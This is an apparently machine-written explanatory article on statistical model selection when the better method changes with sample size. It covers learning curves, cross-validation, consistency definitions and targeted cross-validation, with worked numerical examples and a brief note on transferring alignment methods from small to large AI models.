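# Selecting the best method when rankings reverse with sample size

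## Choosing between methods by their measured error

Model selection means using data to choose one of several methods for the same task. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month can fit a logistic regression, a decision tree or a neural network to its past records. The usual way to choose is to measure each method's error rate on records not used for fitting and keep the method with the lowest rate. That result applies to the amount of data the hospital had at the time. With a hundred times as many records, another method may do better, because some methods learn a rough pattern from few records and then stop improving, while others start badly but keep improving. A similar reversal can happen when researchers compare training techniques on a small AI model and apply the best one to a large model.

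### Candidates, loss and the learning curve

The methods being compared are called candidates. A candidate is a whole procedure for turning data into predictions, not the particular predictor it produces from one data set. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, treat it as a mapping from a data set of any size to an estimate. For example, logistic regression is a candidate, and the coefficients the hospital gets from last year's records are one output of it. Candidates can be very different from each other. The examples of selection in *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) include choosing the variables in a regression, the number of layers in a neural network and the best technique for an online data competition.

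A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is. Yes-or-no predictions are commonly scored with zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Numerical predictions are commonly scored with squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. A predictor's risk, or error, is its average loss over all possible new cases. Under zero-one loss, an error of 0.07 means seven wrong answers per hundred new cases on average.

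A candidate's error depends on how many training examples it had, and also on which ones they happened to be. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, take out the second influence by averaging over all the training sets of size n that the same source could have produced. Write M for the candidate, S_n for a random training set of size n and R for the risk of a fitted predictor. The averaged error is then

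error of M at n = E[ R( M(S_n) ) ],

and its plot against n is the learning curve of M. (Researchers who work on neural networks often use the same term for a plot of error against the number of optimisation steps. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and it is a different thing.)

Most learning curves fall as the sample size n grows, though some rise for a stretch. Studies often find that a power law with an offset, a·n^(−b) + c, fits measured curves well. The offset c is the error that no amount of data removes, a sets the size of the error that data can remove, and b sets how fast that part shrinks. Viering and Loog found no formula that fits every learner.

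### Two candidates whose curves cross

Suppose candidate A has error 0.05 + 2/n and candidate B has error 20/n. The numbers are made up, but both curves have the power-law form, with b equal to 1. A could be a simple model with few parameters to estimate. It would learn fast, but its error would never drop below 0.05 because it cannot represent the whole pattern. B has ten times as much to learn, but its error keeps falling toward zero as n grows.

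| Training examples (n) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.200 |
| 360 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The crossing point is the n at which 0.05 + 2/n equals 20/n. Subtracting 2/n from both sides leaves 0.05 = 18/n, so n = 360. A is the better candidate below 360 examples, and B is better above 360.

A single summary number hides these reversals. One popular summary, the area under the learning curve, averages a candidate's performance over several sample sizes. Viering and Loog object that it treats all of those sizes as equally likely and cannot show whether two curves cross. Averaged over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, A has an error of 0.057 and B has 0.074. A has the lower average even though B has the lower error at two of the three sizes, and at the largest B's error is 1/25 of A's.

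### Cross-validation

An analyst can't observe the true error curves and has to estimate the errors from n examples. Scoring each candidate on the same examples that trained it makes its error look too low, especially if the candidate is flexible enough to nearly memorise its data. Arlot and Celisse trace this observation back to 1931. The remedy is to keep some of the data out of the training. The simplest way to do this is the hold-out, which works as follows.

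1. Divide the n examples at random into a training set of size n_1 and a test set of size n_2 = n − n_1.
2. Fit every candidate on the training set alone.
3. Have each fitted predictor predict the test examples, and average its losses.
4. Select the candidate with the smallest average.

The choice based on a single split depends a good deal on chance, and cross-validation reduces that dependence by repeating the comparison over several splits. In V-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into V equal parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the others, and selects the candidate with the lowest average error. With 1,000 examples and V = 10, each round trains on 900 examples and tests on 100. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case V = n, where each round trains on 999 examples and tests on the remaining one, which requires 1,000 fits per candidate. In a voting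 version of cross-validation, the analyst instead selects the candidate that wins the most splits.

Real outcomes contain noise, so even a perfect predictor would show some error on the test set, but this noise need not change which method ranks first. *Consistency of Cross Validation for Comparing Regression Procedures* (Yang, 2007) models outcomes as Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is random noise, and splits each candidate's total squared test error into three terms. The first is the sum of the squared noise, which is the same for both candidates and cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The second is the squared distance between the fitted function and f, which the analyst wants to compare. The third is a product of the noise and the difference between the two functions. It has mean zero, and with a large enough test set it becomes too small to change the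 ranking.

Selection depends on correctly identifying which of the leading candidates has the lower error, and this is a different task from estimating each error accurately. Arlot and Celisse cite 1992 experiments by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out gave the best estimates of error but ten-fold cross-validation made better selections.

Even with exact error estimates, cross-validation can still choose the wrong method, because it compares errors at n_1 examples, while the analyst usually means to refit the winner on all n. With 400 examples and five folds, for instance, every fit uses 320 examples. At that size A's error is 0.056 and B's is 0.063, so A wins, but on the full 400 B would have the lower error (0.050 against 0.055).

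### The classical definition of selection consistency

A selection rule takes data and returns one candidate, and cross-validation is the best-known example. Statisticians want such a rule to find the best candidate almost every time once it has enough data. Older work stated this requirement for lists of models that included the true one. Yang extended it to arbitrary regression procedures, which need not be models, and to do so he first had to define "best".

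One procedure is asymptotically better than another if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a constant c > 0 such that for all large enough n

P( loss of the worse procedure ≥ (1 + c) × loss of the better one ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is the chance of an exception that we tolerate. Once n is large, the worse procedure's loss must exceed the better one's by at least the proportion c in all but a fraction ε of cases. Because this margin is relative, both losses may still shrink to zero. A selection rule is consistent if the probability that it selects the asymptotically better procedure tends to 1 as n grows. Yang (2006) had already used the same notion for classifiers in *Comparing Learning Methods for Classification*. In both settings, he proved that cross-validation is consistent under certain conditions, including some on how the analyst divides the data.

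If we treat the curves for the two example candidates as their actual losses, the error of A divided by the error of B is 0.1 + n/400. This ratio is 2.6 at 1,000 examples and 25.1 at 10,000, and it grows without limit, so B is asymptotically better and a consistent rule must eventually select B. At 100 examples B has nearly three times the error of A, but consistency does not restrict which method the rule selects at that size. A rule that always selected B without using the data would be consistent for this problem. It would fail on a different problem where A's error floor was zero, which is why, as Yang remarks, selection only becomes useful when several kinds of data source are possible and the same rule has to work for all of them.

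The definition therefore assumes that one candidate stays best once n is large. Yang makes this an explicit condition of his theorem, and says that where neither procedure is asymptotically better, consistency is "hard to define (or may be irrelevant)". A single crossing meets the condition, since the order of A and B never changes again after n = 360. The condition fails when the order keeps changing as n grows. Zhang, Ding and Yang (2021) point out in *Targeted Cross-Validation* that earlier consistency results had all assumed a permanent winner, and they widen the definition so that the best candidate may depend on n.

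Failing to find the best candidate is not always harmful. In Yang's example, two nested models are both correct, and one is a special case of the other. A reasonable rule may keep picking the needlessly large model with some probability at every sample size. This makes the rule inconsistent in selection, but the fitted function converges to the truth whichever model it picks.

### What the choice is for

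How much that failure matters depends on what the analyst wants. A geneticist looking for the genes that cause a disease wants the true model, and the answer should not change just because the next study is twice as large. Someone who only wants good predictions from the data at hand does not need the true model. Ding and colleagues observe that the selected model may have beaten a few close competitors by luck and still predict about as well as any available, though it would be a poor guide to how the data arose.

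Even the true model may not predict best. In one simulation, Ding and colleagues generated time series in which each value depended on the ten values before it, then fitted models using one to fifteen earlier values. With 2,000 or 3,000 observations, the true model, which used ten, predicted best. With 100 or 500 it did not, because the errors in estimating so many coefficients outweighed their benefit. In another simulation, none of the candidates was true, and the best number of earlier values kept rising with the sample size, so no single model stayed best.

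Arlot and Celisse report that Yang proved in 2005 that, in regression, no selection procedure can both find the true model consistently and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) uses the common name for this conflict, the AIC-BIC dilemma, after two standard criteria that score a model by its fit minus a penalty for each parameter. AIC's penalty per parameter is constant, which suits prediction, while BIC's grows with the logarithm of n, which suits the search for the true model.

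Choosing the method that will predict best at a larger sample size is another aim, and cross-validation was not designed for it. Suppose an analyst has 100 examples today, expects 1,000 next year and must commit to one candidate now. A is the right choice for today's predictions but the wrong one for next year's, when its error would be 0.052 and B's would be 0.020. No way of splitting the 100 examples will reveal this, because every training set has fewer than 100 examples and A leads at all of those sizes. Selection consistency does not help either, because it concerns what a rule would select if it had the larger sample. The analyst can measure both candidates' errors at several small sizes, fit a curve to each and extend it, but the choice then depends on the formula for the curve, and Viering and Loog warn that such fits can overfit.

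Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often has to make this kind of choice, because experiments on small models are quick and cheap but the models that matter most are large. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a search, run by copies of Claude, for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. The strong model had 4 billion parameters, a size chosen partly to keep experiments fast, and the best method did extremely well on it. The same method brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, though Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea and scored it simply. In a later Anthropic report, methods found on small models against ten kinds of alignment failure stayed effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim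 that safety interventions discovered in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones, and they want the law to require large laboratories to release small versions of their models for such work. These findings and claims concern whether a method still works on a larger model, not whether it still beats its rivals there. Two methods can both keep working while their order reverses, just as A and B both improve with every added example. Scale in these cases also means the number of parameters, whereas the consistency theorems are about the number of training examples, so applying them here requires additional assumptions.

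## Why the better method changes with sample size

A candidate's expected error has two parts that respond differently to more data. Bias is the error that would remain if the analyst averaged the candidate's predictions over many training sets. It arises when a method cannot represent the true pattern, as when the analyst fits a straight line to a curve. Variance is the error that comes from the chance makeup of a particular training set, and it shrinks as the set grows. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, A's constant 0.05 represents bias, while 2/n and 20/n represent variance. (Bias, variance and noise add up exactly to the expected error under squared loss, but the relation is looser under zero-one loss.) A candidate with less variance but more bias than another can therefore have lower error on small samples and higher error on large ones.

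### Rigid and flexible methods

Ng and Jordan (2001) worked out one such example in detail in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, two ways of fitting the same kind of classifier. Both give each feature a weight, add up the weights and predict "yes" if the total is positive. Logistic regression chooses all the weights together so that the predictions match the training labels as well as possible. Naive Bayes takes one feature at a time, estimates how common it is among the "yes" cases and among the "no" cases, and combines the estimates as if the features were independent within each class.

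With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because both converge to linear classifiers and logistic regression converges to the best one. But naive Bayes may get close to its final error with far fewer examples. With d features, logistic regression needs on the order of d examples, whereas naive Bayes can need only on the order of log d. Each estimate in naive Bayes is a proportion, and the chance that a proportion is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the sample size. There are about 2d proportions to estimate, so the sample only has to grow with log d to keep them all accurate. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies d by 100 but only doubles log d.

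Accurate proportions can still give inaccurate predictions, because a small error in the weights will flip many answers if many cases have totals close to zero. Ng and Jordan add a condition that such cases are rare, and show that it holds, for example, when most features carry information about the label and the features are independent within each class. In that situation, though, both methods approach the same final error, so their curves need not cross. The theory explains how a crossing can occur, but not at what sample size to expect one on a given data set.

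The evidence came from 15 data sets in the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. Each curve was averaged over 1,000 random divisions into training and test data. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits and predicting whether a Boston house price was above the median. The general trend agreed with the theory. Naive Bayes had the lower error on small training sets, and logistic regression approached or overtook it on larger ones. The problems were all small, with at most a few hundred training examples.

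Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, ran a comparison over a far wider range of sizes. A decision tree splits the cases by one question after another, and can represent patterns that a weighted sum cannot. It should therefore have less bias than logistic regression and more variance. They took 36 real two-class data sets, whose largest training sets ranged from 320 examples (diabetes records) to 1.2 million (patents). For each data set they did the following:

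1. Set aside between a quarter and a third of the data for testing.
2. Draw a training sample of about five times the number of parameters in the logistic model.
3. Train every method on that same sample and score them all on the same test cases.
4. Repeat with larger and larger samples until the training pool runs out.
5. Do all of this ten times and average the curves.

Logistic regression did better on smaller training sets and trees on larger ones. This often held within a single data set, so differences between the problems in small and large data sets don't fully explain it. A large comparison from 2000 had found that logistic regression beat C4.5, the standard tree program, on UCI data. Perlich and colleagues attribute that result at least partly to the small size of those data sets.

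Their review of older work suggests that variance alone can produce a crossing. Domingos and Pazzani had built artificial data on which a rule learner had no bias, and naive Bayes still beat it on small samples. But when Kohavi compared trees with naive Bayes on nine UCI data sets, the same method led at every size on all but one of them. He judged that in most cases the curves would not cross even with much more data. If a crossing lies outside the range of sizes measured, one method will appear to lead permanently, and that range can vary widely even within one study. In the study by Perlich and colleagues, the diabetes curve covers an eightfold range of training sizes (from about 40 to 320), while the patent curve covers a range of more than five-hundredfold.

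The crossing point also depends on how noisy the problem is, so the better method can differ between two data sets of the same size. Perlich and colleagues found that a simple measure of how well signal can be separated from noise predicted well which method would eventually win on a data set. Trees won where the classes were easy to separate, and logistic regression won where they were not.

### Methods that grow with the data

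So far each candidate has had a fixed form or a fixed level of flexibility, but many methods become more complex as they receive more data. A tree program can make more splits when it has more examples to split, for instance. A series estimator shows the effect in numbers. It treats the unknown function f as a sum of waves of increasing frequency,

f(x) = β_1 φ_1(x) + β_2 φ_2(x) + β_3 φ_3(x) + …,

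where φ_j is the j-th wave and the coefficient β_j is its true strength. The analyst estimates the first k coefficients and ignores the rest. Each ignored term adds its squared coefficient to the error, which is bias. Each estimated term adds the variance of its estimate instead. If the noise has variance 1 and f has an average squared size of about 1, that variance is about 2/n.

Suppose β_j = 1/j². Including term j lowers the expected error only if its squared coefficient, 1/j⁴, is larger than 2/n, which requires more than 2j⁴ examples.

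| Term | Examples needed before including it helps |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 32 |
| 3rd | 162 |
| 5th | 1,250 |
| 10th | 20,000 |

The best number of terms grows like the fourth root of n, so a method that adds terms at this rate will eventually beat any method that stops at a fixed number. For example, five terms are best between 1,250 and about 2,600 examples, and after that a sixth helps. With more noise, each extra term needs more examples before it helps. If the noise variance were 9 instead of 1, each estimate would have a variance of about 10/n and every threshold in the table would be five times as high. The same mechanism would favour logistic regression over trees on noisy data.

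When only one of two methods grows, their performance curves usually cross once. When both grow, the ranking can depend on what each adds at each stage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two teams in an online data competition that keep trying new tools as they see their validation scores. Neither team is a fixed procedure, so there is no reason to expect the one that leads with 10,000 examples to lead with a million.

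### Two methods that change places without end

Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that the better method can keep changing forever as the sample grows, even if the source of the data stays the same. They compared two series estimators. With n training examples, model 2 uses n^(1/4) terms, rounded down, and model 1 uses one term fewer. The models therefore differ by a single term, which changes as n grows. It is the 8th in the series at 4,096 examples, the 10th at 10,000 and the 100th at 100 million.

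The true coefficients alternate between blocks where every coefficient is zero and blocks where the j-th coefficient is 1/j². If the extra term falls in a zero block, model 2 estimates a coefficient that is really zero, which can only add error. If it falls in a non-zero block, model 2 includes a real part of f that model 1 leaves out. The blocks are so long that the sample size has to be cubed to get from the end of one to the end of the next.

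| Training examples | Position of the extra term | True coefficient | Better model according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^4 to 2^12 | 2 to 7 | 0 | Model 1 |
| 2^12 to 2^36 | 8 to 511 | 1/j² | Model 2 |
| 2^36 to 2^108 | 512 to about 2^27 | 0 | Model 1 |
| 2^108 to 2^324 | about 2^27 to 2^81 | 1/j² | Model 2 |

The claim about the zero blocks is correct, because model 2's squared loss there exceeds model 1's by exactly the square of the useless estimate. The claim about the non-zero blocks fails for the coefficients as stated. The proof in the manuscript accepted by the journal *Bernoulli* uses n^(−1/2) as the squared coefficient of the extra term. But that term is at j = n^(1/4), where the coefficient 1/j² is n^(−1/2) and its square is 1/n. The estimation error also shrinks like 1/n, so the squared coefficient does not dominate it as the proof requires.

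Model 2 has the lower loss when the squared error of its extra estimate is below 1/n. That estimate has a variance of about 2/n and is close to normally distributed, so for large n model 2 has the lower loss only about 52% of the time, whereas the proposition requires this probability to tend to 1. Model 2 is also slightly worse on average, since including the term removes a bias of 1/n and adds a variance of 2/n. It can have the lower loss more than half the time and still be worse on average because its advantage is at most 1/n, while its disadvantage can be much larger. Model 1 has the lower expected error at every training size from 16 upwards, in both kinds of block, so the two expected-error curves never cross.

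The table of thresholds in the previous part shows why a small change in the coefficients decides the outcome in this example. A rule that uses n^(1/4) terms stops close to the point where one more term neither helps nor hurts. If the coefficients shrink slightly more slowly, as j^(−1.9) instead of j^(−2), the squared extra coefficient becomes n^(−0.95). Its ratio to the variance of 2/n is then n^0.05/2, which grows without limit, though very slowly. Model 2 becomes better on average at about a million examples. It wins about 81% of the time near the end of the first non-zero block and more than 99.99% of the time throughout the second. Each zero block must also exclude its upper end, as it does in the paper's diagram but not in its formula. With both changes, the ranking does alternate forever.

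The error affects only the illustration, which Zhang and colleagues do not use to prove their main theorem about cross-validation. Even the corrected illustration shows only that a pattern like this is possible, and nobody should expect to see it in practice. Its first three reversals come at sample sizes of about a million, 69 billion and 3 × 10^32, so no real analyst would have enough data to reach the third.

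### Data that change as the sample grows

In the cases above, every training set came from the same source, but the ranking can also change because the source does. Suppose the hospital from the first example gets a hundred times as many records by pooling its files with other hospitals'. The new records may describe older patients or different treatments, and the method that was best for the old population may not be best for the mixture. Only part of the change would then be due to the number of records. The analyst can separate the two effects by drawing small random samples from the pooled data and comparing the methods on those. Ng and Jordan drew their small and large training sets from the same pool, as did Perlich and colleagues, so a change of source cannot explain their crossings.

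Theorists deliberately let the source change with n. In this setup, called a triangular array, each sample size has its own row of data and its own distribution. The usual reason for doing this is sparsity, which means that only a few of the many available variables affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues consider two ways of selecting variables, one that works best when the number of relevant variables grows like log n and another that works best when it grows like n^(1/10). If theorists assumed a fixed source, they might conclude that the same method is always best once n is large enough, which would be little help to someone choosing at an ordinary sample size. Letting the number of relevant variables vary with n gives each method a range in which it can be better.

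These growth rates describe what happens as n goes to infinity and can mislead at realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, log n is about 14 and n^(1/10) is about 4, so if we take the two formulas literally, the supposedly sparser case has more relevant variables. The order doesn't change until about 3 × 10^15 examples. A triangular array lets a theorem cover cases where the better method changes with sample size, but it does not predict when a particular pair of methods will change places.

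### Real and apparent reversals

A reversal is real if the expected errors change order. Measured errors can change order even when the expected errors do not, and this is likely near a crossing point, where the expected errors are almost equal. In the two-curve example, A's error at 400 examples is 0.055 and B's is 0.050. Suppose the analyst compares one fitted version of each on 500 test cases, and on 6% of the cases exactly one of the two is wrong. B should make 2.5 fewer mistakes than A, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 5.5 mistakes, so A will make fewer mistakes roughly three times in ten. A plot of the measured curves could therefore show several crossings where the expected curves have only one.

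Scoring both candidates on the same test cases reduces this problem, because cases that are hard for every method then affect both scores. Averaging over many random divisions of the data reduces it further, which is why Ng and Jordan's curves, averaged over a thousand divisions, are smoother than those of Perlich and colleagues, averaged over ten. But all the divisions reuse one collection of cases, and if that collection is small and unusual, the averaged curve will be smooth but still wrong about the wider population. The difference between the two curves should therefore be large compared with its uncertainty on both sides of a supposed crossing.

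Unequal tuning can also produce a misleading reversal. Most methods have settings the analyst must choose, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of the penalty on large weights in logistic regression, and the best setting usually depends on n. Suppose an analyst picks a strong penalty because it works well with 100 examples and keeps it for 100,000 examples, but retunes the tree's depth at each sample size. Logistic regression's performance will level off early, and the tree will overtake it. The ranking of these two procedures does reverse, but the result does not show that trees would beat a logistic regression whose penalty was also retuned.

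Perlich and colleagues dealt with this by using methods that usually perform well without manual tuning. Before the main comparison, they tested variants of each method, including penalised logistic regression and versions that average many fitted models, to see how much the choice of variant mattered. The crossings they found therefore apply to largely automatic methods. A specialist who carefully tuned both methods at every sample size might find the crossing at a different size, or none in the same range.

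## Consistent selection when the best candidate may change

The classical definition of selection consistency assumes that one candidate stays best once the sample is large. An analyst with a fixed amount of data often wants only to find the best candidate for that amount. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the neural network DenseNet121 scored significantly higher than MobileNetV2 on PCam, a collection of microscope images of tissue, when each was trained on 24 images, but significantly lower when each was trained on 240. DenseNet121 is therefore the better choice for someone with 24 images, whichever network would score higher with a million.

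Zhang and colleagues widened the definition to fit this aim. Their method, targeted cross-validation, also lets the analyst give some cases more weight than others when comparing candidates. They prove that, under certain conditions, it selects the best candidate for the current sample size with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

### A separate problem for each sample size

The theory uses the triangular array described earlier, in which row n contains n independent examples. The distribution may change arbitrarily from one row to the next. If it is the same in every row, the array describes an ordinary fixed source.

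In practice, an analyst has only one row, say the one with 800 examples. The other rows are hypothetical problems, and the theorem describes how the chance of a wrong selection changes across them as n grows.

Statisticians had already used arrays in which the best available predictor changes with n because the list of variables grows. Greenshtein (2006), in *Best subset selection, persistence in high-dimensional statistical learning and optimization*, argues that these arrays match practice, because people with more data tend to consider more explanatory variables. One of his examples is a system for reading handwritten zip codes. Its raw input was 256 pixels, but its designers also considered combinations of up to seven pixels, which gave about 10^16 variables for 7,291 training examples. Greenshtein required only that the chosen predictor's loss approach that of the best one. Zhang and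 colleagues set a harder goal, because their rule must select the best candidate itself.

### Weighting the cases that matter

Suppose the hospital from the first example mainly wants good predictions for patients over 80, who make up a tenth of its records. The method with the lowest error across all patients may not be the best for this group. The hospital could train and test only on patients over 80, but it would throw away nine tenths of its data, much of which may help with this group too.

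Targeted cross-validation keeps all the data and changes the scoring. The analyst chooses a weight function W_n, which gives each kind of case a weight of zero or more and averages 1 over the population. Here the weight would be 10 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else. If f is the true function and f̂ is a fitted one, the weighted loss is

loss of f̂ = square root of the average of W_n(x) · (f(x) − f̂(x))²,

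where the average runs over the whole population. A weight of 1 for every case gives the ordinary loss.

The analyst selects by hold-out, multiplying each squared test error by the weight of its case before summing. The weights affect only the scoring, so the analyst can still train each candidate on patients of all ages. A method trained only on patients over 80 can also be a candidate, and the comparison will show whether the younger patients' records help or harm.

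Zhang and colleagues give two other uses for the weights. An analyst who knows which outcomes are noisier can give them less weight. Someone interested in a single point x* can centre the weights there and narrow them as n grows. The question then changes with n, so the best candidate can change even if the source of the data stays the same.

### The best candidate at the present sample size

For two candidates, write g_n for the good one at sample size n and b_n for the bad one. The labels carry an n because the candidates may exchange them from one row to another. Candidate g_n is the better one if, for every training size n_1 from l_n up to n,

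P( loss of b_n ≥ (1 + c) × loss of g_n ) → 1 as n → ∞,

where both candidates train on n_1 examples from row n.

The lower limit l_n is a training size from which the ranking agrees with the ranking at n. It must grow without bound as n grows but stay below n. If l_n is much smaller than n, the analyst can set aside a large test set without changing the candidates' ranking, but if it is close to n, almost all the data must go into training.

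The margin c sets how far apart the two losses must be. Because the weighted loss is a square root, a margin of 0.1 means that the squared loss of b_n is at least 21% higher. The margin may depend on both n_1 and n, and it may shrink toward zero, which matters when the candidates become more alike as they grow. Suppose the true function has 10 terms, and one method estimates only those terms while another also estimates an eleventh whose true coefficient is zero. If every estimated term adds the same error, the larger method's squared loss is about 10% higher. With 100 true terms and one unnecessary term, it is only about 1% higher. If the number of terms keeps growing with n, the proportional gap vanishes. Neither method is then better under the classical definition, but the smaller method can still be better under the newer one.

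With more than two candidates, the best one must beat each of the others in this sense. The list of candidates may change with n, but its length must stay below a fixed number. Zhang and colleagues leave lists that grow without limit to future work.

A selection rule is consistent in the new sense if the probability that it selects g_n tends to 1. The main theorem shows that targeted cross-validation is consistent in this sense if the training size is at least l_n and the test set is large enough. How large the test set must be depends on the margin, the weights and the losses. The theorem also assumes bounded noise variance and a limit on how far a few very large errors can dominate a candidate's loss.

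| | Classical definition | Definition for a changing winner |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate to find | The one that stays better at all large n | The best one at the present n |
| Source of the data | The same for every n | May differ from one n to another |
| Gap between the losses | At least a constant proportion | May shrink as n grows |
| Training sizes at which it must lead | All large sizes | From l_n up to n |

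The classical definition is a special case of the newer one. If one candidate is better at every sufficiently large training size, then any l_n that grows without bound, however slowly, eventually exceeds every size at which the ranking is different.

Some more recent theory does not use the wider definition. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a stronger version of Yang's theorem but still assumes that one candidate stays better once the sample is large enough. His risk dominance condition requires the worse candidate's extra error to exceed the better one's by a constant proportion, with high probability, at all sufficiently large sample sizes. Lei also observes that ordinary cross-validation compares candidates at a particular sample size, usually n or the training size. The wider definition fits that description more closely, since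 its target also depends on n.

### A case with numbers

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the lower limit with a small example involving two estimators. The outcomes follow y = x² plus noise, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst wants good predictions only for x between 0 and n^(−1/8), a region that narrows as n grows. At n = 10,000, it runs from 0 to about 0.32.

The first estimator takes the true curve, x², and estimates only a vertical shift. The true shift is zero, but the estimate equals the average noise in the training set. If the noise variance is 1, the expected squared loss is 1/n_1, where n_1 is the training size. The second estimator always predicts zero. Its squared loss is the average of x⁴ over the region, which is n^(−1/2)/5. This loss depends on n because the region narrows toward x = 0 as n grows, but it does not depend on n_1.

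At n = 10,000, the second loss is therefore 0.002 for any split. The first loss is also 0.002 when n_1 = 500. Because the noise in the example is normally distributed, we can also calculate how often the first estimator has the lower loss.

| Training size (n_1) | Expected squared loss of the first estimator | Squared loss of the second | Chance that the first has the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
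| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.002 | 47% |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.002 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

With all 10,000 examples, the first estimator has an expected loss of 0.0001 and is clearly better. An analyst who trained on 200 examples and tested on the other 9,800 would rank the two in the wrong order. More test data would not help, because the second estimator has the lower expected loss at that training size.

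The crossing point for a given n is 5√n, which is 50 at n = 100 (half the sample) but only 5,000 at n = 1,000,000 (0.5% of the sample). Five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation trains on far more data than this, so in this example it would be safe at any large n.

Training just above the crossing point is not enough for consistency, because the training size has to grow faster than √n. With 10√n training examples, the first estimator has the lower loss 84% of the time, however large n is. One lower limit that works is l_n = n^(3/4). At that training size, the first estimator has the lower loss 84% of the time when n is 10,000 and about 99% of the time when n is a million.

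In the example, the first estimator has the lower expected loss with the full sample at every n above 25, so the best candidate does not change. Only the training size at which the comparison becomes reliable changes with n.

### Reversals between the training size and n

The best candidate may change with the sample size n, but the ranking must not reverse between the training size and n, or the wrong candidate will measure better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if g_n is better at n but not at a slightly smaller size, it may be impossible to tell which candidate is better after splitting the data.

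In the two-curve example from the first section, B becomes better above 360 examples. Cross-validation can detect this only once the training part contains more than 360 examples, so the range of sample sizes where it selects the wrong method depends on the split.

| Share of the sample used for training | Sample sizes at which B is better but A leads in training |
|---|---|
| 90% | 361 to 399 |
| 80% | 361 to 449 |
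| 50% | 361 to 719 |
| 10% | 361 to 3,599 |

One crossing does not prevent consistency, because the sample size n eventually leaves the affected range. If the source is fixed and the ranking keeps reversing forever, every reversal is followed by another such range, so a rule that always trains on the same share of the data keeps returning to sample sizes where it ranks the candidates in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their example of endless alternation by considering only selected sample sizes, such as 2^12 and 2^36. For each of these, the intended winner is supposed to have led at every sample size from the cube root of n up to n.

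The definition covers only training sizes below n. Applying the result to a candidate refitted on the full sample therefore requires assuming that the last example does not reverse the ranking. This assumption is usually harmless, but it means that even the claim about the present n rests on results at smaller sizes.

An analyst does not know l_n and cannot calculate it from the theorem, but repeating the comparison at several training sizes is a partial check. Someone with 240 PCam images who trained on a tenth of them (24) would probably choose DenseNet121, even though MobileNetV2 scores higher at 240. Repeating the comparison at 100 and 200 images might reveal the change. If the ranking stayed the same at those sizes, that would be some evidence that it also holds at 240, although it could still reverse above 200.

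The theorem does not cover sample sizes above n. In the two-curve example, correctly choosing A at 300 examples does not indicate that B will later overtake it. Under the classical definition, a consistent rule eventually finds a candidate that remains best for all larger samples. The newer definition does not guarantee this, because it assumes no relation between rows, so one row cannot be used to predict the next. The theorem also does not cover model scale.

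### Averaging and voting over repeated splits

An analyst who repeats the comparison over K random splits can combine the results by averaging the errors or by voting. Averaging reflects the size of each difference, while voting counts only which candidate had the lower error. If A has errors of 10, 10 and 40 in three splits and B has errors of 11, 11 and 12, A wins the vote two to one, but B has the lower average error (11.3 against 20).

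Zhang and colleagues prove that both versions are consistent when selection with a single split is, but under different conditions on the number of splits. Voting requires only that this number be independent of the data, so the analyst cannot keep adding splits until a favoured method leads. Averaging also requires that the number stay below a fixed limit as n grows.

The difference comes from the proofs. Suppose a single split finds the best candidate 98% of the time. The other candidates then receive 2% of the votes on average, however many splits there are. They can receive half the votes or more in at most 4% of samples, because otherwise their average share would exceed 2%. As the success rate of a single split approaches 100%, this 4% limit falls to zero. The argument works even though the splits reuse the same data and so are not independent.

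For averaging, the proof relies on the fact that a candidate with the lowest error in every split also has the lowest average. The chance that another candidate has a lower error in at least one of the K splits is at most K times 2%. This bound is 10% for five splits but 200% for 100 splits, which is too high to be informative. Lei restricts the number of splits in his theorem for the same reason. He adds that the number could grow slowly if one knew how quickly the other conditions take effect as n increases.

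The restriction may therefore come from the method of proof rather than a real weakness of averaging. Yang conjectured that if either averaging or voting is consistent, the other generally is too. In his simulations, which used 100 random splits and samples of 100 to 1,600, averaging did best overall and a single split was clearly worse than either. Voting did poorly when the true function was a straight line and most of the data was used for training. The linear and quadratic models were then both correct and hard to tell apart. When only one of the simple models was correct, or neither was, voting did about as well as averaging or better.

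The two versions can also disagree about which candidate is better at the same training size. In the example with x², at n = 10,000 and n_1 = 300, the first estimator has the lower loss 56% of the time but the higher average loss (0.0033 against 0.0020). If the test set measured the losses exactly and the training sets barely overlapped, voting over many splits would favour the first estimator and averaging would favour the second. Voting would choose correctly for the full sample here, but only because the ranking happens to reverse at a smaller training size when one counts wins than when one averages losses.

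Repeating the data split mainly removes the luck of a particular split. It cannot correct a training size on the wrong side of the point where the rankings reverse, and it may not make up for a test set that is too small. Yang compared a model that always predicts zero with one that predicts the average outcome of the training set. Even with results averaged over every possible split, consistent selection required the test set to grow faster than the training set.

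### A simulation of weighted selection

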